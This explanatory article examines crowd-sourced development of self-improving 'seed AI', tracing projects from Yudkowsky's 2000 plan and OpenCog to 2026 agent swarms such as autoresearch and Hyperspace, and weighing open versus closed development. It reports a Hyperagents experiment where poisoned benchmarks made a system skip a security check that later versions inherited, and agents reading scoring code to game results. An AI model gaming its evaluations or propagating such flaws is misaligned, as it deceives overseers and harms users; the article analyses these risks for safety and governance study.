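# Crowd-sourcing the development of a seed AI: safety risks and governance of open collaborative design

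## What a seed AI is and what a crowd would contribute to it

A seed AI is an AI system that people build to improve its own design repeatedly, starting from modest ability. Its builders make it just good enough to find and fix some of its own faults, and they count on each better version to help make the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. The companies pursuing this today mostly work in private with hired staff. Developers could instead work in public and let anyone join, as volunteers do with much of the world's software. Versions of that idea range from an open-source plan of 2000 to the agent swarms of 2026. Most of the contributors would be strangers to one another, and whether they could build a seed AI safely depends first on what they would be changing.

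### From Good's argument to Yudkowsky's term

The argument behind seed AI predates the term. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, finds still attached to the subject. Good thought people would benefit only if the machine were docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

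I. J. Good thought that building an ultraintelligent machine would depend on a better understanding of the human brain or of human thought. Yudkowsky (2002) argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that a successful project would more likely begin with a primitive general intelligence and develop it into a complex one, with the system itself doing part of the work.

He split any self-improving process into an improver and the material it works on. Human culture improves itself weakly, because accumulated knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get while the brains doing the work stay roughly the same. A seed AI improves itself strongly, because a better design also makes it a better improver. An ordinary open-source project is a weak self-improver, because the code gets better while the programmers stay about as clever as before.

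Yudkowsky wrote that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that human programmers would probably dominate the whole process in the early period. In his account, the AI at first helps about as much as an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs more efficient without redesigning them. Later it can improve a handful of its own components, and then it takes over a significant portion of the work while the programmers still supply nearly all the creativity. Later still, the AI and the programmers make the same kind of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. If he is right, the crowd would do most of the improving for a good part of an open project's life, and the system's behaviour would come largely from what strangers had contributed.

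Writers disagree about how much human involvement the terms "seed AI" and "recursive self-improvement" allow. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Seed AI* reserves the name for a system that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others count only the fully autonomous kind. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) allows for human approval. This usage suits an open project best, because the stricter definitions would exclude any project in which people accept or refuse changes.

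### One turn of the loop

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine what it does. A training program sets the weights, rather than a person writing them by hand. It shows the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Further training may replace the examples with scores from people who rate answers or programs that check them. The model is surrounded by ordinary software, including its standing instructions (the prompt), its memory and tools, and the code that runs the training. A programmer can read that software line by line, but nobody can yet read a set of weights that way and say reliably what the model will do.

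Pu and colleagues divide a turn of the loop into four steps. They illustrate these steps with examples, including a coding agent (a model that writes and edits software on its own) that keeps submitting repairs it has never tested.

1. **Diagnose.** The agent goes through its record and identifies the missing tests as the weakness.
2. **Propose.** It drafts a new line for its standing instructions: run the tests before submitting.
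3. **Evaluate.** It tries the new instructions on coding tasks it had set aside for the purpose, and looks for harm to its other work.
4. **Install.** If the results hold up, the new line stays, and the altered agent goes on to the next turn.

Because the agent now works differently, it also collects different experience, which informs the next diagnosis. The evaluation step is a gate that a change must pass before it enters the official version, so much depends on how far people can trust the result.

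The same agent could make a deeper change. It could revise the rule that selects which of its past attempts go into training, so that it learns more from corrected mistakes. Or it could revise the procedure that comes up with such rules, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Pu and colleagues keep the term recursive self-improvement for systems that can make this last sort of change, which is narrower than the common sense in which each better version helps to produce the next. They put it in two lines:

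*h*ₜ₊₁ = *A*(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁)

(*B*ₜ₊₁, *U*ₜ₊₁) = *U*ₜ(*B*ₜ, *h*ₜ₊₁, *F*ₜ₊₁)

Here *t* counts completed turns, and *h* is whatever governs how the system does its tasks, including its weights and prompts. *A* is the learning process that updates *h* from new experience *E*. *B* stands for the choices about how the system learns, such as which data to select. *U* is the procedure that revises those choices, using feedback *F* on performance and on earlier attempts at improvement. The second line is recursive because *U* appears on both sides, so the current procedure produces its own replacement. Most established methods don't do this. For instance, AutoML, which searches automatically for good learning algorithms and settings, changes *B* but not its own search rule.

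### How much of the work AI did by late 2026

AI systems already do quite a lot of the labour of AI development, but much less of the direction. Claude, Anthropic's model, had written more than 80 percent of the code going into the company's official codebase by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By September it led 26 percent of the company's model research and development under human supervision, ABC News reported. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents finished, without any help, an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models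 to users.

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot determine how large the speed-up was.

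People still chose the goals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's staff as setting priorities, judging which results to pursue, and deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

The evidence on AI models' judgement is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour and asked its models for a better next step. The best model's suggestion beat the human's 64 percent of the time. Where the human's move had already been good, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Salvaggio describes a study in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished research papers and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could set up experiments but did not abandon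 approaches that had clearly failed. This looks like the later part of Yudkowsky's progression, with AI doing a large share of the work and people supplying most of the direction.

### What outsiders can hand in

An open-source project keeps one official version of its code where anyone can read it. An outsider who wants to change something makes a copy, edits it and submits the changes. A maintainer, someone with authority over the official version, then accepts or rejects them. Anyone who dislikes the maintainers' decisions can start a fork, a separately developed copy over which the original maintainers have no authority. Forks are common and often useful, but for a seed AI they also mean that maintainers can keep a change out of the official version without being able to stop others from developing it elsewhere.

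A crowd could offer such a project a good deal besides code.

| Contribution | What arrives | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Edits to the training program, the tools around the model, or the software that reviews changes | Any step of the loop, including the rules for later changes |
| Data and feedback | Text, records of completed tasks, ratings of answers | What the model learns, and which weaknesses the diagnosis turns up |
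| Trained models | A full set of weights, or a small addition to existing ones | Behaviour directly, with no readable text for a reviewer to check |
| Computing time | Volunteers' machines doing part of the training or evaluation | The weights or scores that those machines send back |
| Experimental results | Reports that a method worked or failed | Which ideas the project pursues and which it drops |
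| Tests | Tasks, with programs that score the answers | Which later changes count as improvements |

Computing time includes decentralised training, in which many separately owned machines train one model together over the internet.

Tests deserve more suspicion than they usually get. A reviewer may approve a faulty test because it does no immediate harm to the system, but the project then keeps changes that score well on it and discards better ones. False experimental results can similarly misdirect months of honest work by other people.

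Setting the project's direction is harder to crowd-source than the rest of the research. OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases, borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Outsiders could do nearly all of the last five, but the maintainers still decide what enters the official version, however many people send suggestions.

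### Open design, open release and closed development

People often use "open" to describe both how a system is designed and how it is released. Open collaborative design means that outsiders can see the work and submit changes while the system is being built. Open release means publishing a finished system's code or weights, whoever built it. A company can train a model privately and then publish the weights, which is open release without open design. A volunteer project could build in public but withhold its strongest weights.

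Closed development means that one organisation chooses its staff and keeps the work private. It also leaves that organisation free to publish the result.

The risks of open design come from what strangers put into a system while it is being built, whereas those of open release come from what they do with it once they have it. A project that works in the open and publishes each version faces both kinds of risk, and an argument that settles one may not settle the other.

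### Why an accepted flaw matters more here

Ordinary open-source projects also accept bad changes. A bug in a photo editor can annoy or endanger many users, but it normally doesn't affect who reviews the next change or how well they review it. In a seed AI, an accepted change can alter the systems that propose or judge later changes, and its effects can then reach parts of the design its author never touched.

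Pu and colleagues describe some direct evidence for this, from an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can edit its own improvement procedure. Contaminated benchmark tasks led the system to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks that were new to them, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. This is one experiment on one system, so it doesn't show how common such inheritance is, but it is evidence against assuming that good data later on will undo the effects of earlier bad data.

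Closed development has the same problem in principle. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they go in. The company says that rare misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour that conflicts with their makers' intentions, could compound as models build their successors.

Self-improvement can repair flaws as well as spread them, because a better reviewer can find older mistakes. When Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its public website. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the flaw is in the part that does the checking.

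Suppose a project receives 1,000 proposed changes a month, of which 20 are harmful, some by mistake and some by intent. If review catches 95 percent of the harmful ones, about one a month gets in. In a photo editor, that would mean about a dozen bugs a year. But suppose one of them alters the program that reviews changes, so that it catches only 90 percent of the harmful ones. From the following month, an average of two a month will get in, even though the crowd's proposals are no worse than before.

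## Open attempts to build self-improving AI, 2000 to 2026

No crowd has built a seed AI so far, but a few open projects have set out to, and others have built parts of a self-improvement loop. These projects differ a good deal in what they let outsiders change.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed an open-source effort to build a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005. He expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted a smarter-than-human intelligence to exist first. He also thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. In an open project, a clever idea might attract the programmers to build it, so the original team would not have to build everything itself.

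The crowd would work mainly on Aicore and Flare. Aicore was to be the AI's common framework, into which outside developers could plug modules that each dealt with one subject, such as chess or cash flow. Flare was to be a programming language that stored programs and data in an easily labelled text format, which would help software inspect and change other software. The first product would help programmers write and debug ordinary business software. Yudkowsky expected that if this saved companies money, an industry would grow up around it and bring in more volunteers and computing power.

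Yudkowsky wanted contributing to be as easy as possible. Eric Raymond, a programmer who wrote influential essays on open source, had observed that projects get fewer contributors the more steps they make people go through, and Yudkowsky took this as a design rule. The rule is awkward for anyone who wants to build a seed AI safely, because every check on a contribution makes contributing harder.

The last stage of the plan was much less open. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would employ the core developers and run the official version. The seed AI, which Yudkowsky called Elisson, might need a centralised effort. Once it seemed able to reach superintelligence, the Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer available and run it there. He had earlier thought of running the final program across the internet, but gave that up partly because it would be a tempting target for regulators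 and protesters. He also preferred leaders who believed in the goal, so that they wouldn't back out at the last moment. The crowd would have built most of the tools but had little say over whether to run the final program.

Yudkowsky wrote that if the Institute used its position as maintainer, or clauses in the licence, to force the project in one direction, that "may simply result in the open-source project being forked away". He proposed instead to lead by technical excellence, and to make the design so modular that the official version could absorb whatever a rival added. That might work against a fork that adds features, but it would do nothing about one that removes a safeguard.

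He was also prepared to escape regulation. The project would move abroad if laws became too inconvenient, and might switch to anonymous, distributed development if a government banned AI research outright. That switch could have kept the work going, but would have made it very hard to hold anyone responsible for a bad change.

None of this got far beyond written plans. Yudkowsky described the first version of Aicore as simply an idea, and for Flare he had half a megabyte of notes but no specification fit to publish. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note saying that it did not currently plan to use an open-source method and that a private research team would design the seed AI instead. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He kept the open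 strategy as a fallback in case the problem turned out to be harder. On this account, he had originally wanted open development because the job looked too big for a small team.

### OpenCog

The Singularity Institute returned to open source in 2008 as a sponsor of OpenCog, a project that began when Ben Goertzel's company Novamente released part of its AI software to the public. OpenCog stored facts and concepts in a shared network called the AtomSpace, which separate programs for reasoning, learning and directing attention could all read and change. Anyone could take the code and submit improvements, and Google paid students to do some of the early work through its Summer of Code. Goertzel and a small group of developers stayed in charge of the overall design. They hoped the system would eventually learn to improve its own programs.

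OpenCog never came close to self-improving AI. It remained a research framework, used for virtual characters and for some of Hanson Robotics' talking robots. Its developers eventually began rebuilding the core as OpenCog Hyperon, with backing from SingularityNET, another organisation that Goertzel founded, and the original code became a legacy version. Goertzel and Joel Pitt, an OpenCog developer, argued that open development could itself make a self-improving system safer. OpenCog's history doesn't test that claim, because the software never became capable enough for a flaw to do much damage. It does suggest that opening the code won't make up for not knowing how to build such a system.

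### Karpathy's autoresearch

By 2026, AI agents could do much of the programming, so a crowd could consist of agents that people ran on their own machines. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a program of about 630 lines of Python. Its licence lets anyone copy and change it.

The user writes instructions in one file, points an existing coding agent at the project and leaves it running. The agent edits only one other file, the script that trains a small language model. It might change the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). It then trains the model for five minutes. A third file, which the agent is supposed to leave alone, measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each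 byte of that text using the model, so lower is better. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old script and tries something else.

Recoverability, meaning how easily and completely someone can undo a bad change, is about as high as it can be here, because a failed experiment wastes only five minutes. But the agent only undoes changes that worsen the score, so it keeps a change that harms something else without worsening the score.

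VentureBeat describes two separate runs, which other published accounts sometimes conflate. In one, the agent completed 126 experiments overnight and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In the other, it worked on a 12-layer model for two days and tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 helped. Karpathy then applied those 20 changes to a larger model, though Kahn (2026) points out in *The Karpathy Loop* that it was still fairly small. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

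The starting point matches the record list of nanochat, Karpathy's open project for training small models, where the best time on 4 March was 2.02 hours. Karpathy and a contributor, ddudek, had cut the time from the previous record of 2.76 hours by switching to another training dataset. That one change saved 27 percent, more than twice what the agent gained from 700. The comparison gives a sense of scale, though it is a little unfair to the agent because later gains are usually harder to find.

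Several Hacker News users called autoresearch a roundabout way of tuning settings, which older search methods can do without a language model. Karpathy replied that the agent can write any code it likes and learns as it goes. He reported that a second round had cut the time again, to 1.65 hours, partly through new features in the model's design. This supports both sides, because the agent did more than tune settings, but Karpathy had told it to look at another open project for ideas.

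Another worry was that so many experiments would "spoil" the test text, because some changes score well by suiting its quirks. Karpathy's results are fairly reassuring, since the improvements carried over to a larger model and the time-to-GPT-2 record uses a different benchmark from the one the agent was working on. It is less clear that a five-minute run can show which changes would help in a long one, because a change could speed up early learning but leave the model worse in the end.

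Karpathy open-sourced the tool but did not set up a shared project, so each user's improvements stayed in that user's copy unless they chose to submit them somewhere. A person reviews any change that breaks the nanochat record. nanochat's rules require the change to work across model sizes, not just the one it was tuned for, and the code to be clean and readable. Contributors must also declare any part that a language model largely wrote and that they do not fully understand.

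The small model poses little danger. nanochat's documentation compares talking to a model of this grade to talking to a kindergartener. But the agent that edits the script is far more capable, and Karpathy described it as writing arbitrary code with access to the internet. Prime Intellect, a company that later tested leading models on a similar task, ran each one in a sandbox where it could see only its own working directory and a read-only dataset. This precaution takes little effort, and anyone who leaves such an agent running overnight would be wise to adopt it.

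### autoresearch@home

Karpathy wrote that the next step was to emulate a research community rather than a single PhD student. Others took up the idea within days. One group built autoresearch@home, modelled on SETI@home, a project in which volunteers lent their idle computers to the search for alien radio signals.

A participant supplies an agent and a GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. The agent looks up the best result so far, proposes a change, tests it on the participant's machine and publishes the outcome to a shared record on a memory service called Ensue. If the change beats the best score, the new script becomes the baseline for every other agent. Failures are recorded too, so that other agents needn't repeat them. Participants supply the ideas, the computing and the results, while the organisers keep control of the shared record, the target and the rules.

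The organisers' main check on participants was an email asking them to confirm that they were real. This does little against a Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many contributors, because email addresses are easy to get. The check on results was potentially much better. Austin Baggio, one of the organisers, argued on Hacker News that anyone could reproduce a score by running the published code for five minutes. However, a user in the same discussion found that the links to the code changes led to error pages, and people cannot reproduce a result without the code that produced it.

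Whether a result can be reproduced also depends on the hardware. A faster GPU completes more training in five minutes, so unless the project corrects for this, a participant can replace the baseline just by using better hardware.

*630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents*, a blog summary by Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, reports that the project grew from 13 agents to 81 in four days. One agent ran 188 experiments in a day, and another wrote 5,895 hypotheses that nobody tested. The summary says Karpathy's two-day run produced 29 improvements from 276 experiments, but Karpathy reported about 20 from about 700, so the summary's other counts are best treated as approximate too.

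Its most useful finding is how much scores vary by chance. One agent made 100 runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the scores varied by about 0.002 bits per byte. Many of the announced gains were no bigger than that. A swarm makes this problem worse because it keeps the best of many results. If agents try 100 changes that have no effect, and 0.002 is the standard deviation of the scores, the luckiest change will look about 0.005 better than it really is. That is more than the 0.004 gain the summary credits to better starting values for the weights, one of the swarm's ten findings. The other agents then build on the lucky script, and an agent that finds a real improvement of 0.003 will usually discard it because it scores worse than the fluke.

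The solution is to repeat promising runs before anyone adopts them. Prime Intellect's rules for its own test took a similar approach, requiring the average result to pass a test of statistical significance before it counted as a record. Each record therefore requires several runs instead of one. Some agents in autoresearch@home took up checking and statistics without being assigned the work, but under the launch rule, a better score was enough to replace the baseline.

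An offshoot project, auto-discovery, had a different weakness. According to Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, its agents could collect known solutions from public code and read the scoring program to find out how much error it tolerated. An agent that does this may score well without discovering anything.

### Hyperspace

The company Hyperspace put the same loop on a peer-to-peer network, where participants' machines pass results directly to one another. Hyperspace's *AGI* (2026), the front page of its public code repository, describes a three-stage system. An agent that finishes an experiment immediately broadcasts the result to the other machines. Within a couple of minutes, the machines sync their copies of a shared leaderboard, and a few minutes later the result goes into a public archive. Each agent reads the others' results before choosing its next experiment.

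A person can create an agent just by opening a web page, and earns points for time online and work done. Besides training language models, the agents work on search ranking, investment strategies and software tools. They also write papers and rate one another's from 1 to 10, and papers rated 8 or higher feed into later experiments. These ratings are another kind of verifier, the term for whatever decides that a change passes. Unlike a low prediction error, which is at least a measurement, a high rating from another agent may only mean that the two agents share the same blind spots.

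Hyperspace describes the network as having no central server, but parts of it are centralised. The company supplies the software, six fixed machines help newcomers connect, and agents reach the archive through a controlled gateway. Each agent writes to its own branch, and nobody merges those branches into the main version. This is safer than autoresearch@home in one respect, because no result automatically replaces everyone's starting point. But agents can still adopt each other's findings directly from the broadcasts, so a bad idea can spread without being merged.

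The published numbers for Hyperspace are inconsistent. Its April page lists 660 agents and 27,247 experiments, and includes a sample record of the network, dated 11 March, with the same totals. The March version of Hyperspace's *AGI* includes a record with the same date and hour, but gives 67 agents and 1,369 experiments. Both versions have the same detailed counts of 1,369 language-model runs, 13 search experiments and no financial ones. Apparently someone updated the totals at the top of the record but not the detailed counts. The figures for 11 March should therefore be 67 and 1,369. This record is not evidence that the network had grown by April, though it may well have grown a great deal.

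The figures for the first night are also hard to reconcile. VentureBeat repeats the company's count of 35 agents and 333 experiments. The results table under that heading on the March page credits 564 runs to the top-ranked agent alone, so the table must cover a longer period or count something else. In the best-known story from that night, one agent found that a standard way of setting the initial weights cut its error by 21 percent, and 23 others adopted it within hours. But the same page lists only 23 trials of that technique, and there should be at least 24 if 23 agents followed the first. Ideas probably did spread through the network, but the exact number of adopters is doubtful.

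In a more careful proposed rewrite of the page, Hyperspace counted 194 agents and 646 branches, figures that outsiders could check against the archive, and explained how to rerun an experiment. Hyperspace also warned that some of the financial results came from synthetic data, that the early experiments were too few to be statistically significant, and that many of the "discoveries" were already well known. The April page has none of these warnings.

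The two swarms also got conflicting results from at least one technique. VentureBeat lists weight tying, in which a model uses the same numbers to read words in and to predict words out, among the advances that Hyperspace's agents rediscovered. In autoresearch@home, it raised the score to 3.216, far worse than the scores below 1 in good runs. Both results may be right, because a technique that suits one model and machine can ruin another, so a project that pools findings from strangers has to record the conditions along with each result.

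Hyperspace also tried decentralised training. The company reports that 32 anonymous machines, including consumer laptops, jointly trained a language model in 24 hours, though other efforts, such as Covenant-72B, have been much larger. Work on Hyperspace's public code seems to have slowed soon afterwards. Beam's *hyperspaceai/agi*, a page on a site that tracks AI tools, lists the repository as "stalling", 28 days after its last commit. The listing doesn't show how many agents were still running.

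### How much of the loop they closed

Autoresearch's agent edits the training script of a much smaller model, as Kahn notes, so VentureBeat is wrong to describe it as reading "its own source code". The smaller model is never used to propose changes, and the agent's weights are the same after 700 experiments as before the first.

| Project | What could improve | What judged a change | Did the improved system make later improvements? |
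|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity* | Aicore, Flare and eventually the seed AI | Maintainers at first, later the AI as well | Planned, never built |
| OpenCog | The shared AI framework | Maintainers | A long-term hope |
| autoresearch | A small model's training script | A score after five minutes | No |
| autoresearch@home | A shared version of that script | The same score, from participants' machines | No, but agents learned from shared notes |
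| Hyperspace | Small models, tools and strategies | Scores, and ratings by other agents | Only in part, through tools that agents could adopt |

The swarms are weak self-improvers in Yudkowsky's sense, because they accumulate notes while their agents stay about as capable as before.

Hyperspace comes closest to a stronger form of self-improvement. Its agents write software tools, and its leaderboard tracks how widely other agents adopt them, so a useful tool could make the whole network better at its work. In April the company also added a command that trains a model further on the network's own experiment records. If the agents then ran on that model, they would be helping to train the model they run on, but Hyperspace does not say that they do. Experiments such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents do let an agent rewrite its own code, but they were run by research teams rather than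 crowds of strangers.

The missing step is to train the model that powers the agents using what the swarm finds. That takes far more computing power than a five-minute run and involves far more than 630 lines of code. Karpathy expected the leading AI companies to do it anyway, by having swarms of agents tune small models and then trying the best ideas on larger and larger ones. Those companies have the computing power and can read the public results. An open swarm could therefore speed up AI self-improvement at a closed company, and the swarm's contributors would have no say in how the company used their work.

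## Choosing between open and closed development

A team that wants to build a seed AI has to decide early whether outsiders can see and change its work. The team can start in private and open up later, but it can't make code secret again once people have copied it. Nobody has built a seed AI either way, so the arguments for open and closed development rest mostly on theory, experience with ordinary software and comparisons with other dangerous technologies.

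### What openness is meant to fix

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, preferred open development, though they called this an intuition and acknowledged arguments against it. One reason they gave was that a private team struggles to attract as much criticism as a public codebase gets. They cited Linus's law, the programmers' saying that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for someone to find. Outside theorists, too, can only find specific flaws in a design they can see.

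Bill Hibbard, who had written open-source visualisation software since 1989, also argued for open development in *Open Source AI*, a 2008 conference paper. He was responding to researchers who hoped to prove mathematically that an AI would stay friendly to people as it changed itself. Hibbard argued that if nobody can prove this, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. He thought publication would help even with a proof, because proofs often contain errors and outsiders can check whether the software meets the proof's conditions.

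Both arguments are strongest for code. People can't determine what a set of weights will do by reading them, so a crowd would also have to test a seed AI. Even when code is open, people may not read it.

Openness might also limit the power of the people in charge. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone. Hibbard compared AI's designers and funders to elected politicians, who act on behalf of others and may be tempted to serve themselves. He thought the temptation would be intense in AI because so much is at stake. The usual protection is to let everyone see what such people are doing.

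But people who can see a decision can't necessarily change it. Yudkowsky's plan would have published the tools but left one institute to decide whether to run the seed AI. Developers can also spread power without publishing code. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that companies developing very capable AI should have shareholders all over the world and work within government rules. That would spread the profits, although a small shareholder may have no more say than a small contributor.

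The most practical argument for open development is that secrecy can fail too. Someone might subvert a closed group's leaders, an outside power might seize the work by force, or a member might defect for money or after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt thought no group could be confident of avoiding all of these. They were probably right, but a secret that leaks after two years has still delayed outside access by two years. A thief may also get only one ageing copy, whereas an open project gives everyone each new version. The argument works well against relying on secrecy alone, but it is a weaker reason to publish.

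### Hostile forks

Goertzel and Pitt took seriously the risk that terrorists would fork an open project and build something destructive. They were somewhat reassured that a lot of dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it, probably because people who join such groups can seldom turn cutting-edge research into a working system. They said nobody could quantify this protection.

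A lack of skilled engineers is less of a barrier to adapting public code than it was in 2012, because a group without them can now ask an AI agent to do the work. An open seed AI project would lower this barrier further, because it would publish a system designed to modify its own code.

Hibbard expected well-meaning builders to outcompete malicious and incompetent ones, and their AIs to restrain any harmful ones. He thought there would be time for this because progress would be gradual up to human level, and an AI would then need years or even decades to learn from the world before its intelligence increased rapidly. He also expected democratic governments, with more resources than anyone else, to win the race.

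*The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* argues that algorithms alone are not much help to bad actors, because their systems would also need data about the world, and others could detect them gathering it.

These replies are more convincing if a project publishes only code. Trained weights already contain what the system has learned from its data, so a fork that copies them skips both the years of learning and the conspicuous data gathering. A project can't recall weights once it has published them. The fork would still need computing power to develop the system further, and computing power is much harder to get than a copy of the code.

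Supporters of secrecy often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Hibbard thought this a poor analogy, because nuclear weapons are useful only for killing and harming people, and the elites who hold them lose wealth and legitimacy by using them. An elite with a very capable AI could use it selfishly to become more powerful and to stop anyone else from building one. This is a good reason to worry about closed development, but it doesn't show that adding hundreds of other owners would be safer.

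Hibbard also cited his own experience of opening his visualisation software. Nothing he had feared happened, and its users repeatedly surprised him with their generosity. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal. It also comes from software that was of very little use to anyone who wanted to do harm.

### Bostrom's short-term and long-term accounts

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the most detailed account of the effects of openness. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code and ideas as soon as practicable, so his analysis is more about how fast AI spreads than about the danger of accepting changes from strangers.

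He thought openness does good in the short term, since free code lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. The effect is small because so much is already public.

Over a period long enough for new research, whether openness speeds up progress depends on why people invest. A company that can't keep an idea to itself has less reason to pay for developing it. But open researchers duplicate less of one another's work and avoid patent disputes. Openness can also benefit companies, because researchers like to publish and are easier to recruit if they can, and a firm may profit from an idea it shares by being the first to use it. Bostrom concluded that one developer choosing to be more open probably speeds up progress, while a rule forcing everyone to be open could speed it up or slow it down. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm at this stage.

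For the long term, Bostrom asked whether designers could make a very advanced AI do what they intended, and whether the people who controlled it would use it for the common good. Faster development leaves less time to prepare for either problem. Extra openness could also speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety researchers already tended to publish. Bostrom thought this effect was fairly weak, and how much it matters depends on whose interests one counts. People alive now might gain a great deal from getting advanced AI sooner, whereas for future generations it matters most that nobody causes a catastrophe first.

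He gave more weight to losing the option to pause. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and the leader is never far ahead. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A leader with a year's advantage can take that time and stay ahead, but one with a month's advantage would lose its lead to someone less careful. The same goes for any precaution that makes the AI slower. The more competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

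The strongest argument against developing a seed AI in the open is probably that the maintainers cannot pause forks. Every important check that must be passed before work continues takes time. If the maintainers pause the official project for six months to complete one, others can keep developing copies of its latest version.

Bostrom argued that AIs built from the same code may have the same flaw, and that open development makes this more likely. A hundred forks might therefore all fail in the same way. He was replying to the hope, held by some people, that many AIs would keep one another in check.

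Openness makes it less likely that one large developer will monopolise AI, but it may help a small group to do so. Bostrom illustrated this with a simple model in which a working AI needs several key ideas and each team's chance of finding them rises with its size. If a small team has a 10 percent chance of finding any given idea within some period, a team ten times larger has a 65 percent chance. If both must find five ideas on their own, the large team is about 11,700 times as likely to get all five, but if four are already public, it is only 6.5 times as likely to find the last one. An open project could therefore give a small, unaccountable team a realistic chance of success if ideas are the bottleneck, whereas the rich and governments would keep their advantage if the bottleneck is computing power.

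Bostrom's best argument for openness concerns safety research. A team can fool itself more easily about its AI's safety than about its performance, because it gets more objective feedback on performance. Outside critics should therefore improve safety more than performance. They may also be more willing than insiders to work on safety, which benefits everyone. He added, however, that volunteers might find performance work more fun, or a better way to show off their skill. The swarms of 2026 partly support this last point, since their leaderboards rewarded better scores rather than safer systems.

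He therefore judged each kind of openness separately:

- **Safety methods.** Sharing them is clearly good, provided it doesn't give away too much else.
- **Goals, plans and governance.** Openness here is generally good, because rivals who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to rush.
- **Capabilities.** The effect is mixed. Governments and the public can prepare, but competitors who know how close they are may race harder.
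- **Science and code.** Publishing is less risky while advanced AI is far off, since the information would spread before the critical period anyway. It is most dangerous near the end.

Safety work and capability work overlap more in a seed AI than in other software. A better test for proposed changes is a safety method, but it also helps the system improve faster, so a project that shares the test helps its rivals with both safety and capability.

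The last item suggests starting in the open and closing later. Bostrom saw that a project that can close whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share anything, and that promise was one of the main reasons to be open. When OpenAI was still new, Goertzel noted that it was starting with open-source development but had made no long-term commitment to it. OpenAI is now one of the companies doing most of this work in private.

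### A race that trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

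A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. With *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given the others' choices. If it cuts safety a little, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

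What the teams know makes a large difference:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all choose *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity rises.
- If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks.
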